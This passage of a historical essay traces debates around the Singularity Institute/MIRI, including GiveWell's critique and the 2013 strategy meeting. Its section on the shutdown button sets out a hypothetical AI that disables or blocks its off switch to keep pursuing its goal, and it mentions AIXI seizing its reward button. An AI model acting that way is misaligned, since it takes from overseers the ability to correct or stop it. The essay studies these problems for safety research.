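Academics could also take up the subject themselves. David Chalmers, a philosopher known for his work on consciousness, wrote an article on the intelligence explosion that became the subject of a symposium with 26 contributions. In *The Singularity*, he replied mainly to those that discussed his article in detail. Muehlhauser credited the Singularity Summit with helping to bring Chalmers to the subject. If Muehlhauser was right, a public conference helped start a substantial academic debate without anyone at the institute needing a doctorate.

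In 2011 a LessWrong reader put it to Muehlhauser that essentially no academics believed the institute was doing high-quality research. Shulman replied with a list of academics who valued its work:

- Chalmers and various other philosophers had called its work on decision theory a major advance. Chalmers was frustrated that the institute had not done more to tell academic philosophers about it.
- Bostrom, the economist James Miller and the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, as well as Chalmers, had said that the institute's work was very helpful for their own research.
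- Evan Williams, who had written the dissertation partly inspired by *Creating Friendly AI*, was now a professor of philosophy at Purdue University.
- Nick Beckstead, then a doctoral student in philosophy at Rutgers, had benefited a great deal from talking to the staff.

Shulman called these people a minority but "not negligible", and admitted that the institute had no PhDs on its staff and was not well integrated with academia. Most of the people he named were philosophers, but the reader had asked about AI and machine learning. The reader asked because Yudkowsky had recently said that building Friendly AI mostly requires a rigorous understanding of AGI. If so, people who studied AI should have been able to recognise good work on it. Omohundro was the only AI researcher on the list, and Muehlhauser later described him as associated with the institute.

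Shulman explained that Yudkowsky had done most of the technical work, had spent several years mainly on blogging and his book, and was reluctant to release anything that might help people build AGI. This may explain why AI researchers did not praise the work, but it also means they had little opportunity to judge it.

Shulman also said that more very talented mathematicians and computer scientists were becoming interested, and that some were doing PhDs in AI. He was fairly confident that, with abundant funding, the institute could gradually assemble a competent team that included PhDs from the top programmes. However, there was not yet much of a research team for them to join. He was less confident about attracting enough world-class people to make up a large share of the talent working on AGI. For comparison, he noted that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had 21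 past or future Nobel laureates.

### GiveWell asks for achievements

GiveWell had to decide what to tell donors although its staff were not experts on AI. In its June 2010 post, it said AI brought enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion. But Holden Karnofsky did not think donating to the institute was a strong opportunity to do good.

In the comments, a reader asked whether even a small reduction in existential risk would be worth more than anything a charity could do for people alive today. Karnofsky agreed with the statement taken literally, but was not convinced that any project he had heard of would meaningfully reduce the risk. He was also troubled that most arguments for such charities would sound equally good regardless of the specific proposals or people involved.

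Beckstead compared donating to voting. A voter in some US swing states has about a one in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, and voting can still be reasonable. Similarly, he argued, it could be reasonable to pay for a one in 10 million chance of lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point, an expected reduction of one in a billion. He thought a lifetime of effective donations might achieve that much.

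Karnofsky replied that he did not object to small probabilities when he could trust the numbers. He would pay to prevent a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths. But he could not put a number he trusted on the institute's chance of success, so he compared the case to Pascal's mugging. In that thought experiment, a stranger offers no evidence but promises something so large that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify handing over your wallet.

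GiveWell came to care so much about the staff because someone who cannot estimate a project's chance of success directly can at least ask whether the people running it have succeeded at other difficult things. In the February 2011 interview, Karnofsky told the institute that he saw few achievements he would call impressive, meaning things that many people had tried and few had managed. He gave patents, publications and commercially successful inventions as examples. He said the institute's existing publications were in philosophy, and he questioned the relevance of that field.

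Karnofsky did not think the institute needed any of these things to make AI safe. But he thought that if its staff were unusually insightful and rational, they should be able to achieve something outsiders would recognise. Trying to do so would also test them against something other than their own intuitions.

The staff said they had already accepted the challenge, and cited their attempt to publish in academic journals. They had little to show so far partly because they kept changing direction. Yudkowsky, for instance, had been creating a programming language called Flare that might have become impressive, but he decided it was the wrong problem. Karnofsky accepted there could be good reasons for this but said that, as an outsider, he would wait for the achievements.

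Karnofsky and the staff disagreed more about inventions. The staff feared that publishing generally useful ideas about AI would help someone build a dangerous system first. Karnofsky suggested they could work in harmless areas such as speech recognition and translation, and earn money and prestige. This would have been a severe test for an organisation with about $500,000 a year, and failure would not have shown much. Translation was also less separate from general AI than it looked. In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in a paper that tested it mainly on translation.

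The staff also said they had no immediate plans for more money, so the question for Karnofsky was what to tell existing donors. He asked whether the institute was, in stock-market terms, a "hold", meaning donors should keep giving, or a "sell".

### A donor vouches for the team

When Karnofsky said few impressive people explicitly endorsed the institute's mission, its staff named Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn. They said Tallinn had spent several days in the San Francisco Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas, had not found one, and had become a donor. Karnofsky said talking with Tallinn might help change his mind.

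Karnofsky and Tallinn spoke by phone on 10 May 2011, joined by Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. They continued by email, and both edited the published record (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Karnofsky told Tallinn that he was struggling to evaluate the team because he saw few of the technical credentials he would expect from people who aimed to make useful innovations in AI. Tallinn replied that he had been programming for most of his life and could vouch that the staff were very intelligent and immersed in the problems that had to be solved before anyone could build AGI safely.

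His opinion carried some weight because he had helped build Skype, the sort of achievement Karnofsky had in mind, and had given the institute his own money. But he said he knew little about its research output. He thought its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem of Friendly AI, which many AI developers he had spoken to did not necessarily know about. So he could testify that the staff were clever and had found a real problem, but he offered little evidence that they could solve it.

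Tallinn also passed on a remark by Moshe Looks, the lead AGI developer at Google, who had told a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". Karnofsky wanted this sort of technical endorsement, but the remark doesn't show which of Yudkowsky's ideas Looks meant, or whether he thought the institute's staff could do the research.

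Karnofsky repeated his argument for developing commercial products. Tallinn compared the institute to someone searching for a cure for a terminal disease, and said nobody would insist that the cure also have some other use. This is a good reason not to require a product, but a funder choosing between two research teams would still want to know what each had already achieved.

Tallinn had compared the work to defusing a bomb, but Amodei thought this assumed too much understanding of the situation. He thought there might be no bomb, or that it might look so different that trying to defuse it would set it off. He also thought the terms "friendly AI" and "unfriendly AI" were so vague that they most likely would not apply to what actually happened. If he was right, even a brilliant team might be working on the wrong problem.

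In the emails, Karnofsky asked why people could not build an AI that worked like Google Maps, reporting the best plan and leaving people to decide whether to follow it. Tallinn answered that someone could easily connect such a system to a simple program that carried out its plans. Tallinn was a committed and technically skilled supporter, but when Karnofsky pressed him, he wrote that he was not well versed in the details and hoped to put the arguments to Bostrom the following week.

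Tallinn did not change Karnofsky's mind. In January 2012 a reader of the GiveWell blog asked whether Karnofsky still held his position, and he said he stood by everything in the 2010 post.

### The verdict of May 2012

Karnofsky (2012) gave his full assessment in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, a LessWrong post in which he said GiveWell would not recommend the institute. He spent much of the post disputing its ideas about AI, but he also considered whether it was the kind of organisation a donor should bet on. He said he had to give a lot of weight to the staff's general competence because the institute was not repeating something that had worked before.

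Muehlhauser had read a draft, and agreed that many of the complaints were correct, especially those about past competence. Karnofsky considered this a significant point in the institute's favour. Two months later Muehlhauser (2012), in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, answered in detail:

| Karnofsky's concern | Muehlhauser's answer |
|---|---|
| Few impressive people endorsed the institute's specific arguments | This was generally true, and the institute had not tried very hard to get endorsements |
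| Staff had passed up chances to test their own abilities | Commercial products would distract them from their mission, and it is hard to get quick feedback on forecasts about the next 30 years |
| Staff seemed to spend most of their time on things other than AI or theory | A research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and exceptional mathematicians, so the institute had to build a community first |
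| Someone stole $118,803 in 2009, when the year's budget was $541,080 | The institute had won judgments against two former employees and recovered several thousand dollars, and at least three staff members now checked the accounts |

The theft came to 22% of that year's budget. It was a fair reason for donors to worry about the management, though it was not evidence about the staff's understanding of AI.

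Karnofsky had heard that Thiel and Kurzweil supported the institute, but after watching both speak at Singularity Summits, he had the impression that they disagreed with its views. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil seemed to think safety depended on transparency and strong institutions. They might have supported the institute because they liked the Summit. Their support was therefore weaker evidence than it appeared, because a donation does not show which argument persuaded the donor. Karnofsky did not discuss Tallinn, who had explicitly endorsed the mission, in the part of the post on endorsements.

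Muehlhauser's answer about feedback was only partly convincing. He himself pointed out that FHI also worked on long-term forecasting, yet it had many peer-reviewed publications and Bostrom had won major awards. Working on the distant future therefore cannot have been the main reason the Singularity Institute had so little recognition.

### Should good reasoning show up as success?

The institute was about to spin off CFAR when Karnofsky made his most important challenge to the rationality-first route, which was that he saw no compelling evidence that its staff or supporters were especially rational. He had read most of the Sequences, enjoyed them and disagreed with very little. But he wrote that they did not demonstrate rationality, just as enjoyable essays on what makes a good basketball player would not show that the writer could play.

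He thought the best evidence would be successful businesses, prestigious awards, clear innovations, or wealth and power. He quoted Yudkowsky's own warning not to define the rationalist as anyone but the person "smiling from on top of a giant heap of utility". Staff who were overconfident in their rationality might also blame disagreement on other people being less rational. They would then have little reason to improve their arguments, and might hire only people who already agreed with them.

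Muehlhauser replied that Karnofsky had misunderstood what cognitive scientists mean by rationality. He said research had found that it predicts success in life only weakly, at least at the levels people could then be trained to reach. He thought the organisation's staff were more rational than most people, but admitted that they had often overestimated themselves and that their leaders had often been "pretty irrational" about running it.

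Karnofsky still thought that rationality strongly predicted success among people with as much education and security as most of the institute's supporters had. Muehlhauser answered that the subjects of the studies were privileged Westerners. Another reader thought both could be right, because psychologists' tests measure obvious errors, such as letting a random number affect an estimate. These are rarely the errors that do most harm in a person's life or work.

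Even a weak predictor can provide useful evidence about a whole team. Suppose that people with rare reasoning skill have a 30% chance of achieving something impressive by a certain age, and other able people have a 10% chance. If one person has no such achievement, the odds that they have the rare skill fall by only about a fifth. If seven colleagues all have none, and the cases are independent, the odds that they are a team of rare reasoners rather than of other able people fall to about a sixth of what they were. But the cases would not be independent at an institute whose staff had all chosen the same unusual project, and most of the staff had not tried to start a company or win an award. Karnofsky's argument is therefore stronger when it relies on goals the staff pursued and missed than when it relies on goals they never pursued.

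They had tried to run the institute well. Muehlhauser wrote under Karnofsky's post that when he became executive director, he solved almost every problem by reading what experts recommended, consulting people who had solved it before, and doing what they said. Many of his improvements were described in a beginner's guide to running non-profits. When he phoned the institute's advisers, most said nobody there had asked them for advice before. One reader wondered whether staff who had missed the basics of management might also have missed the basics of AI. Another, who had worked with several small charities, said they often take years to learn such things and feel stupid afterwards.

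If being more rational does as little for success in ordinary work as Muehlhauser's defence implies, it is not obvious why it should do so much for research on Friendly AI. The best answer is that a shopkeeper with poor judgement soon loses customers and can learn from it, while nobody can rehearse an intelligence explosion, so business success is a poor test of the reasoning the institute needed. A better test would be to have the staff forecast events outside their own field and score the forecasts later. Karnofsky said he was open to evidence other than worldly success, but the institute offered no results of this kind in its reply.

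Karnofsky and the institute also disagreed about how impressive its team needed to be. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser had answered some of his criticisms by describing the mission broadly, as gathering experts who would acquire whatever skills the problem of AI risk required. Karnofsky accepted that this weakened those criticisms, but he thought the broader mission required a more impressive team because donors would have to trust the staff to do whatever was needed. If the task were narrow, donors could judge the institute by whether it completed it. He had enjoyed the Sequences, the Harry Potter novel and the Summit, but did not find them impressive enough to justify that trust.

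Karnofsky advised people who wanted to reduce existential risk to put their donations into a fund for future organisations, and thought that withholding money from the institute would probably do more for its mission than giving it. Muehlhauser argued that reforming the institute would be easier than starting again, because it already had donors, supporters and experience. Wei Dai, a LessWrong writer known for work in cryptography, asked Karnofsky to describe an organisation that would meet his standard and estimate the chance that one would appear within five or ten years if donors followed his advice. The question was fair, because the fund would do good only if someone founded a better organisation.

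In January 2014, Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky (2014) discussed existential risk again. Muehlhauser said that he had guessed Karnofsky's views wrongly the last time. Karnofsky explained that he was interested in global catastrophic risks generally and did not want to sharply separate those that could end humanity from the rest.

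## The 2013 argument over which researchers to reach

By the autumn of 2013 MIRI had handed rationality training to CFAR and was inviting mathematicians to research workshops. Karnofsky still thought MIRI's strategy was wrong, though he admitted that he didn't really know what MIRI was doing or why. He had often complained about the strategy with Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science graduate student at Stanford, and Dario Amodei, a biophysics postdoc there. On 27 October the three of them met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser to discuss it.

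MIRI (2014) published a 62-page edited transcript. Steinhardt drafted an accompanying summary of the disagreements, but Yudkowsky thought it expressed his views poorly and wrote his own version of several points. MIRI printed both versions side by side and dropped a couple of points that the participants could not agree on how to phrase.

### A hand-picked team or a field like string theory

Yudkowsky said civilisation was not dealing with the problem of Friendly AI and he did not expect this to change, so MIRI should "just go do it" by gathering people who could work through the theoretical problems and finding the money to pay them. He had little hope of approaching an AGI project thirty years later with results that would make its AI safe, because the builders would have to care about safety from the beginning, far more than any AI project did in 2013. He was therefore more interested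 in people who would do the research themselves than in people who might influence others.

Karnofsky thought the problem was too hard for Yudkowsky and a team he had trained. He thought it needed a decentralised and diverse community of brilliant academics, and that MIRI should try to turn it into a field like string theory, a branch of theoretical physics. String theorists work at many universities, train their own students and criticise each other, and they don't need any single organisation to hire them or approve their ideas. Karnofsky wanted Friendly AI research to be as large and independent, and he thought the field should recruit people who already worked on AI.

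Yudkowsky said he expected Friendly AI to be harder than Karnofsky did, but Karnofsky suspected that Yudkowsky was the one underestimating it. Karnofsky said he thought the chances of solving it were basically zero without help from better AI tools, and that this was why he wanted so many more people. Yudkowsky concluded from the difficulty that most people who tried would produce nothing useful. He said he would find a whole field much more attractive if he could see how everyone might learn to build a Friendly AI without someone using that knowledge to build a dangerous one first.

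Part of the dispute was about how late in an AI's development safety could be added. Yudkowsky expected only 10% of the work to go into specifying what the AI should value, and the other 90% to go into building the rest of the AI rigorously enough that those values survived as it improved itself. If he was right, nobody could add safety to a finished system, and safety researchers would need to design the AI. Steinhardt thought that the more technical work people did on safety, the later in development they could apply it. Building safety in from the start needed the least technical work but much more outreach, presumably because the builders had to be convinced before they began. On this view, even Yudkowsky's plan was a reason to talk to AI researchers early.

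Muehlhauser was puzzled by the claim that MIRI neglected academics, since he saw much of his daily work as engaging them. Yudkowsky had just lectured at MIT, and Paul Christiano had spoken at Harvard about a result from MIRI's November 2012 workshop. Muehlhauser had moved MIRI from studying strategy to technical research at the start of 2013, partly because academics responded much better to technical work. By the end of the day, the participants were mostly arguing about which academics MIRI should approach and what it should ask of them.

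### Why Yudkowsky doubted that academics would make progress

Karnofsky asked what Yudkowsky thought he had that academics lacked, and suggested cause neutrality as one answer. Even brilliant academics, Karnofsky said, choose their problems somewhat randomly and rarely ask which matters most. Yudkowsky agreed, and pointed out that Karnofsky had seen this himself through effective altruism, the movement to do as much good as possible, where a few people mysteriously grasped cause neutrality and most did not. But Yudkowsky thought there were about five other things of the same kind.

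He named self-criticism as one of them. People in computer security and cryptography invent an algorithm and then try to break it. People who proposed designs for Friendly AI almost never did this, he said. His example was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent that has unlimited computing power and acts to maximise its reward. People studied it without noticing that such a system would kill its user to hold down its own reward button. When Yudkowsky started out, he had found the flaw in each of about ten ideas before he arrived at *Creating Friendly AI*. He now called that "crap" too, but still thought it better than what others were inventing.

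Another was what he called a "single magisterium", meaning that a person thinks about Friendly AI with the same skills they use on any other scientific problem. He said that most scientists stop applying what they learned in the lab when they talk about the far future.

Steinhardt objected that the skill was less rare than Yudkowsky thought and that individuals did not need to have it. His adviser often told him off for not criticising his own ideas enough, so the adviser had the skill even if Steinhardt did not. Karnofsky said that fields often have it when their members do not, and Yudkowsky agreed that researchers have an incentive to attack other people's theories. This is a strong argument for a larger field, because a lone inventor has to find the flaws in a design, while in a field of fifty people a rival can find them and publish a paper about them.

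Steinhardt also thought Yudkowsky was being unfair to Hutter and Christiano, who had not necessarily offered their ideas as final solutions. Yudkowsky's other example was Karnofsky, who was in the room. Yudkowsky thought Karnofsky had failed to attack his own proposal for an AI that worked like Google Maps. Karnofsky answered that he had looked for problems with it, had asked other people, and had published it as something MIRI ought to discuss, with a warning that it might be wrong. Amodei called it absurd to suggest that Karnofsky lacked self-criticism, and Yudkowsky agreed that GiveWell was extremely self-critical.

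This concession weakened his case. Someone who is very self-critical about charities but puts forward a naive idea about AI has most likely not spent long on AI. Amodei guessed that Karnofsky had given the idea about 15 hours of thought. Yudkowsky also later revised his own story, saying that he had not been especially self-critical in his early days, but had assumed from the start that the problem was immensely hard and so expected his first ideas to fail. That assumption would be much easier to teach than a rare talent.

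### Circular evidence and the first hundred hours

Amodei thought the argument was circular. They were debating, in part, whether people should think about Friendly AI in Yudkowsky's way, so Yudkowsky could not prove that he had a special ability by saying that he thought that way and others did not. Amodei asked for an example from any other field in which Yudkowsky showed the skill and academics lacked it. Yudkowsky mentioned that computer security experts were well trained in it, which showed only that some academics had it.

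Yudkowsky replied that he did not care whether he was special. He saw people invent theories of Friendly AI and fail to criticise them, and he trusted this observation more than any explanation of it, including his own. Karnofsky accepted the observation but attributed it to Friendly AI not yet being a field. He said that people who engage casually with such a subject often make stupid remarks about it, but get much smarter about it once it gains some credibility.

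Steinhardt therefore advised MIRI to judge newcomers by much more general skills, rather than by whether their proposals were reasonable, for at least their first hundred hours. He said that judging them by their proposals would be as silly as judging Yudkowsky by how well he could program a machine-learning algorithm, which he had never practised. A hundred hours is two and a half weeks of full-time work. MIRI had spent far less time than that with most academics, whom it met in a conversation or after a lecture, so it had hardly any evidence of how they would do with practice.

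Steinhardt also suspected that Yudkowsky rated people's ability by how far they agreed with things he considered obvious. Yudkowsky could see why it looked that way from outside. As an example of how someone might change his mind, he mentioned Benja Fallenstein, a mathematician working with MIRI who had spent many weeks on the problem. He said it would not surprise him if Fallenstein was developing the skill. This is roughly what one would expect from Steinhardt's advice. It also suggests that people could develop the skill by spending time on Friendly AI, without first taking a general course in rationality.

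Karnofsky argued that a lack of cause neutrality was the only obstacle anyone had demonstrated. He expected the other deficiencies to disappear if good academics worked on Friendly AI for whatever reason. He said the task was to solve the cause neutrality problem and get people interested. Yudkowsky answered that this "kind of is the whole CFAR strategy", though CFAR also taught other skills.

Yudkowsky and Karnofsky were closer to agreement than they had been all day, but Yudkowsky still wanted to produce people who would choose the problem because it was important. He considered this so hard that "you can't just give people cause neutrality". Karnofsky did not need academics to change how they chose problems. A student can pick a subject because an adviser works on it, because there is a grant, or because the problem is interesting. If a few cause-neutral people supplied the grants and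 the problems, the other researchers could have ordinary motives. MIRI would need more standing in AI departments for this to work, and CFAR's workshops were not designed to provide it.

### Mathematicians or machine-learning researchers

Karnofsky described two ways to get more people involved. MIRI could interest mathematicians in its work, or it could try to reach academics in machine learning, Steinhardt's field. He thought MIRI was focusing too much on mathematicians, and suspected that it was talking to whichever academics would listen.

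Recruiting mathematicians had some advantages. MIRI's problems at the time were about logic and self-reference, so a mathematician could start on them without knowing how anyone builds AI. Very good mathematicians are also fairly easy to identify. Muehlhauser said he wanted "literally the smartest people in the world" to work on the technical problems and then to think about strategy too. He was starting a reading group on the draft of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that would include some of the workshop participants. Steinhardt thought Muehlhauser was oversimplifying intelligence, because people have different skills and mathematicians' skills might not be the best ones for the job.

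Machine-learning researchers knew what AI systems were like, and one exchange in the transcript is a good example of why MIRI needed such people. Steinhardt said there were strong incentives to work out how to give an AI the right goals, and Yudkowsky asked who was working on it. Steinhardt at first knew of nobody, but then described research in which an expert drives a car and a program infers what the driver wanted, such as smooth roads and no skidding. Yudkowsky had not heard of this. He pointed out that the researchers had specified in advance which features of the road might matter, and Steinhardt agreed that the work was nowhere near a general solution. Still, people outside MIRI were already working on a simple form of a problem that Yudkowsky cared about.

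Later Yudkowsky remarked that neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units, were still around but had lost. Steinhardt was astonished and told him they were "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky meant the older kind, whose admirers had liked not understanding them, and he thought newer versions were easier to interpret. Even so, he was planning which AI researchers to recruit in 2013 and had missed which part of AI excited them most, something a few regular visitors from machine learning could have told him.

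Muehlhauser gave some evidence about mathematicians three months later, in a follow-up conversation with Steinhardt. He had learned from the workshops that people could work all day on problems very close to MIRI's and still produce nothing of value to Friendly AI if they treated them as interesting logic puzzles. By far the most progress had come from people who kept asking how an AI would use the result.

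This counts against recruiting people through puzzles alone, and to that extent it supports Yudkowsky, who doubted that ordinary academic motives would be enough. But asking how an AI would use a result does not require cause neutrality. Engineers ask similar questions about bridges and engines whatever their reasons for taking the job, and a machine-learning researcher would find the question more natural than a logician would. Muehlhauser gave no figures and judged progress by MIRI's own idea of what mattered.

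### The Löbian obstacle

MIRI mainly tried to interest mathematicians by giving them what Yudkowsky called "crisp" problems, stated so exactly that a stranger could start work on one and tell when they had solved it. His best example was the Löbian obstacle, which he had worked out with his colleague Marcello Herreshoff.

Suppose an AI takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe, and it is going to replace itself with a better version that follows the same rule. It cannot check in advance every proof its successor will find, so it has to reason generally that any action the successor proves safe is safe. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb is an obstacle to this reasoning. Under the theorem, if a formal system that can do basic arithmetic can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true" for some statement P, then it can already prove P.

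If a system could prove that everything it proves is true, it could prove that if "0 = 1" is provable, then 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove that 0 = 1. So no consistent system of this kind can prove that everything it proves is true, and the AI cannot fully trust a successor that reasons exactly as it does. It can trust a successor that uses a weaker system, but that successor can trust only one that uses a still weaker system. The AI's reasoning therefore gets worse with each replacement, even though it replaces itself in order to improve.

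Yudkowsky did not think this was a major obstacle to building AI, since a future design might avoid it or somebody might find a simple solution. He valued the problem because it was a definite example of something nobody knew how to do, and because it got people started on the wider question of how an AI should reason about itself. Christiano's work was the kind of answer he hoped for. Christiano proposed that some of the paradoxes arise from demanding infinite precision, so a system might avoid them by using probabilities and allowing a tiny error in what it believes about itself.

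Even Steinhardt had misunderstood what the problem was for. He had heard Yudkowsky say several times that it was not a big obstacle, and took this to mean that it was a small one MIRI still had to overcome. He admitted that he had only skimmed Yudkowsky's paper about it. If a sympathetic computer scientist could make this mistake after several conversations with Yudkowsky, a stranger who read the paper would probably think that MIRI expected to make AI safe by solving a paradox in logic. A clearly defined problem can attract people who don't know why it matters, and put off people who guess the reason and find it unconvincing.

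### The shutdown button

Near the end of the meeting, Yudkowsky suggested another problem, which was to design an AI that can rewrite itself and pursues a goal but has no reason to stop people from switching it off.

His example was an AI whose goal is to build the highest possible stack of red blocks. Suppose it expects to stack 100 blocks if it keeps running and 40 if someone presses the shutdown button, and it estimates a 50% chance that someone will. It can then expect 70 blocks if it leaves the button alone, or 100 if it can disable the button without reducing the stack. So it disables the button, or blocks it with a hand, without any malice or fear of death.

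The obvious fix is to reward the AI for being shut down, but the size of the reward matters. If the reward is worth less than 60 blocks, the AI still prefers to keep running and stops people from pressing the button. If it is worth more, the AI prefers to be shut down and tries to get someone to press the button. Only a reward of exactly 60 makes the AI indifferent, and that number changes whenever the AI's prospects change.

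Steinhardt suggested a program that checks an input every thousand steps and stops if the input is a one. Yudkowsky said this was a property of the machine the AI ran on, and that the AI would build itself a new machine without it. Steinhardt then proposed an AI that achieves its goal as well as it can while always keeping a working off button. Yudkowsky asked whether such an AI would put its hand between a person and the button. Steinhardt agreed that it would, since the button would still work if anyone could reach it, and Yudkowsky told him to solve that problem.

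Steinhardt now understood the problem but thought it was too early to work on it. He expected the hard version to depend on several other problems, such as how an AI should represent itself as part of the world it is reasoning about. He would start with one of those that did not depend on much else. Yudkowsky thought he had arrived at the shutdown problem the same way, by breaking up the larger problem of Friendly AI.

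### Stating a solvable problem or explaining why it matters

Amodei thought Yudkowsky was working too hard on his problem statements. He believed that if MIRI explained in ordinary English what the problem was and why it mattered, academics were smart enough to do the rest. According to the summary, Steinhardt agreed, because academics are trained to formalise a problem once they understand it. Yudkowsky said he treasured it as a miracle when this happened but would not rely on it. He thought MIRI had to solve 50% to 80% of a problem before it could give the rest to anyone else.

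Steinhardt expected Yudkowsky's approach to get more people involved, because it offered them most of a paper for little work. But it saves MIRI little labour. If Yudkowsky has to do 80% of the work on each problem, outside help lets him finish only 1.25 times as many problems as he could alone. If he has to do 50%, he can finish twice as many. A field like string theory could never grow that way. The approach makes sense mainly as recruitment, if some of the people who finish the first few problems go on to state new ones themselves.

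The conversation about the shutdown button was a small test of Amodei's approach. Yudkowsky described the problem in English, and within minutes a good graduate student had formalised the wrong problem. After several more attempts, the two agreed on what the problem was. Amodei was therefore right that academics can do much of this work, but a written explanation might not have been enough without Yudkowsky there to object. Still, an hour of conversation takes much less effort than doing most of the research first.

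Explaining why a problem matters also lets people disagree about which problem to solve. Steinhardt was much more excited about how an AI, even one with unlimited computing power, could learn values it did not start with. He could not state this problem formally, but he offered to write an explanation of why it was important. Yudkowsky had his own version, in which the AI must learn what a species values from its brains without gaining a reason to rewrite those brains. If MIRI had published only its precisely stated problems, it would have left out this one, which had already interested someone in machine learning.

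### Did academic engagement fail for nanotechnology?

Yudkowsky based his doubts about academia partly on the experience of the Foresight Institute, the non-profit that Eric Drexler co-founded in 1986 to prepare for molecular nanotechnology. He said much of his strategy came from the fact that "Foresight tried academic engagement and it didn't work". Amodei wanted to discuss the example because he thought Foresight was wrong about some of the science. They argued briefly about the heat that tiny computers would give off, then moved to another room and did not return to Foresight's history.

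The Foresight Institute tried to reach researchers. By its own account, it held an invitation-only research conference in 1989 and another in 1991, published papers from its 1993 conference in a special issue of the journal *Nanotechnology*, and began awarding a research prize that year. Drexler turned his MIT thesis into a technical book, *Nanosystems*, in 1992.

MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999) describes Foresight's conference of November 1998, where the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Steven Chu gave the keynote and the National Science Foundation sponsored a forum. Of about 300 people who registered, more than 120 were from university or government laboratories and about 40 were from corporate research groups. AI safety attracted much less academic interest in 2013.

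But few of the chemists, physicists and materials scientists accepted Drexler's central idea that microscopic machines called assemblers would build almost anything atom by atom. The chemist Richard Smalley, another Nobel laureate, said Drexler had had a tremendous effect on the field through his books and was now "almost a bystander" at his own conferences. Drexler gave an angry speech insisting that there was no real controversy, since nobody had found a technical argument against him that stood up.

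Government money also went elsewhere. *Will Small be Beautiful?* (McCray, 2005), a history of US nanotechnology policy, credits Drexler and other enthusiasts with bringing the subject to politicians' attention. Drexler testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1992. Mihail Roco, an engineer at the National Science Foundation, then set out to build a more realistic programme without the exaggerated claims, which became the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000. By 2004 federal agencies were spending almost a billion dollars a year on nanotechnology. According to a later article in The New Atlantis, none of it had gone to the kind Drexler proposed.

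Academic engagement succeeded in promoting nanotechnology, but not Drexler's version of it. Yudkowsky could reasonably find this alarming, because researchers might likewise adopt the phrase "AI safety", collect the grants and ignore superintelligence. But Foresight's experience does not show that academics cannot be reached, because Foresight could have lost control for several reasons.

Drexler's ideas may have been wrong, or at least not feasible with any technology that chemists could foresee. If so, the scientists judged them correctly, and the example offers no lesson about how to present a good idea. In the abstract of a paper in *Nanotechnology* (Drexler, 2004), Drexler argued that people seeking funds excluded his vision partly because they feared that public concern about its dangers would threaten their money. Foresight says that "gray goo", Drexler's picture of tiny machines that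 copy themselves out of control, also kept many scientists from taking him seriously. They did not want to be blamed for dangers they considered impossible. AI researchers had the same reason to avoid people who warned that AI research might kill everyone.

In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) later compared nanotechnology with cryonics, which had also grown very slowly. Advocates of both had courted the general public before they did much technical work, and were dismissive of established scientists in the nearest fields. Those scientists resented the attention the newcomers got and worked to keep them out. Muehlhauser was very uncertain whether any of this had mattered, and said that the doubtful feasibility of both technologies might fully explain their slow growth.

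If Muehlhauser was right about the cause, Foresight's mistake was to approach scientists late and rudely, after six years in which its best-known work was a popular book. The Singularity Institute had done much the same, publishing a long series of blog posts for the public and making some harsh remarks about academics. Muehlhauser also found that the obvious ways to build an academic field, such as workshops, fellowships and professorships, often work. That conclusion may be too hopeful, because historians write more about fields that survived, but it draws on several fields, while Yudkowsky had based much of his strategy on one.

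Foresight also lacked a next step for researchers, which Steinhardt and Yudkowsky both wanted to give them. By 2005 it had decided that the lack of a path from current laboratory science to Drexler's machines was a major reason people did not take the subject seriously. It spent the next two years producing a roadmap with the research organisation Battelle and several dozen participants. The roadmap came out in 2007, 21 years after the popular book and seven years after the government's programme began.

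### Cultural distance

On 21 January 2014, Steinhardt and Muehlhauser met again to discuss how MIRI should talk to researchers. According to MIRI's paraphrased record (MIRI 2014), Steinhardt suggested that cultural distance and poor communication might be bigger problems than inferential distance. A researcher who can follow every step of an argument may still stop reading because it sounds like it comes from outside science.

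Steinhardt would begin with concerns computer scientists already had. Badly engineered systems cause harm, and people rely on autonomous systems more each year, so someone has to work out how to prevent unacceptable software errors. Researchers can agree with this without believing that an intelligence explosion will happen. Steinhardt rejected some of MIRI's views and still thought the problem was very important. One of the first things he saw on MIRI's website was a claim he disagreed with, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an AI of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal.

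Muehlhauser had already drafted something similar, titled "Trustworthy autonomous programs". Some people who had seen the idea feared it would attract researchers to barely useful work, much as nanotechnology had attracted people who made better materials. He thought it was worth trying anyway. Steinhardt proposed including the problem of writing requirements that capture what people actually want. Specialists in program analysis were much worse at this than at proving that a program meets a formal requirement, which they already did fairly well. They knew the problem was important, but few worked on it because nobody had a good approach. Steinhardt thought a way to measure progress would attract them, since people tend to work on what they can evaluate.

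Muehlhauser still believed in inferential distance because he kept having the same kind of conversation. An AI researcher would tell him that human-level AI was 300 years away. He would ask whether they had considered that the number of AI researchers was growing, which might speed up progress, and they would say they had never thought about it. These researchers had never studied the question or weighed his arguments, and they did not want to spend time on something that would not affect them for years.

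Steinhardt did not think researchers needed to rely on forecasts of when AI would arrive, because experts have a poor record of predicting technology decades ahead and a researcher's next problem is often the same whether AI is 20 or 100 years away. Muehlhauser objected that someone who expected AI in more than 150 years should perhaps work on preventing pandemics instead. Steinhardt conceded that forecasts should influence which field people enter, but maintained that they should not influence which problem people work on within it. MIRI therefore needed the forecasts to persuade a biologist to change careers, but it could offer an AI researcher a good problem and discuss the forecasts later.

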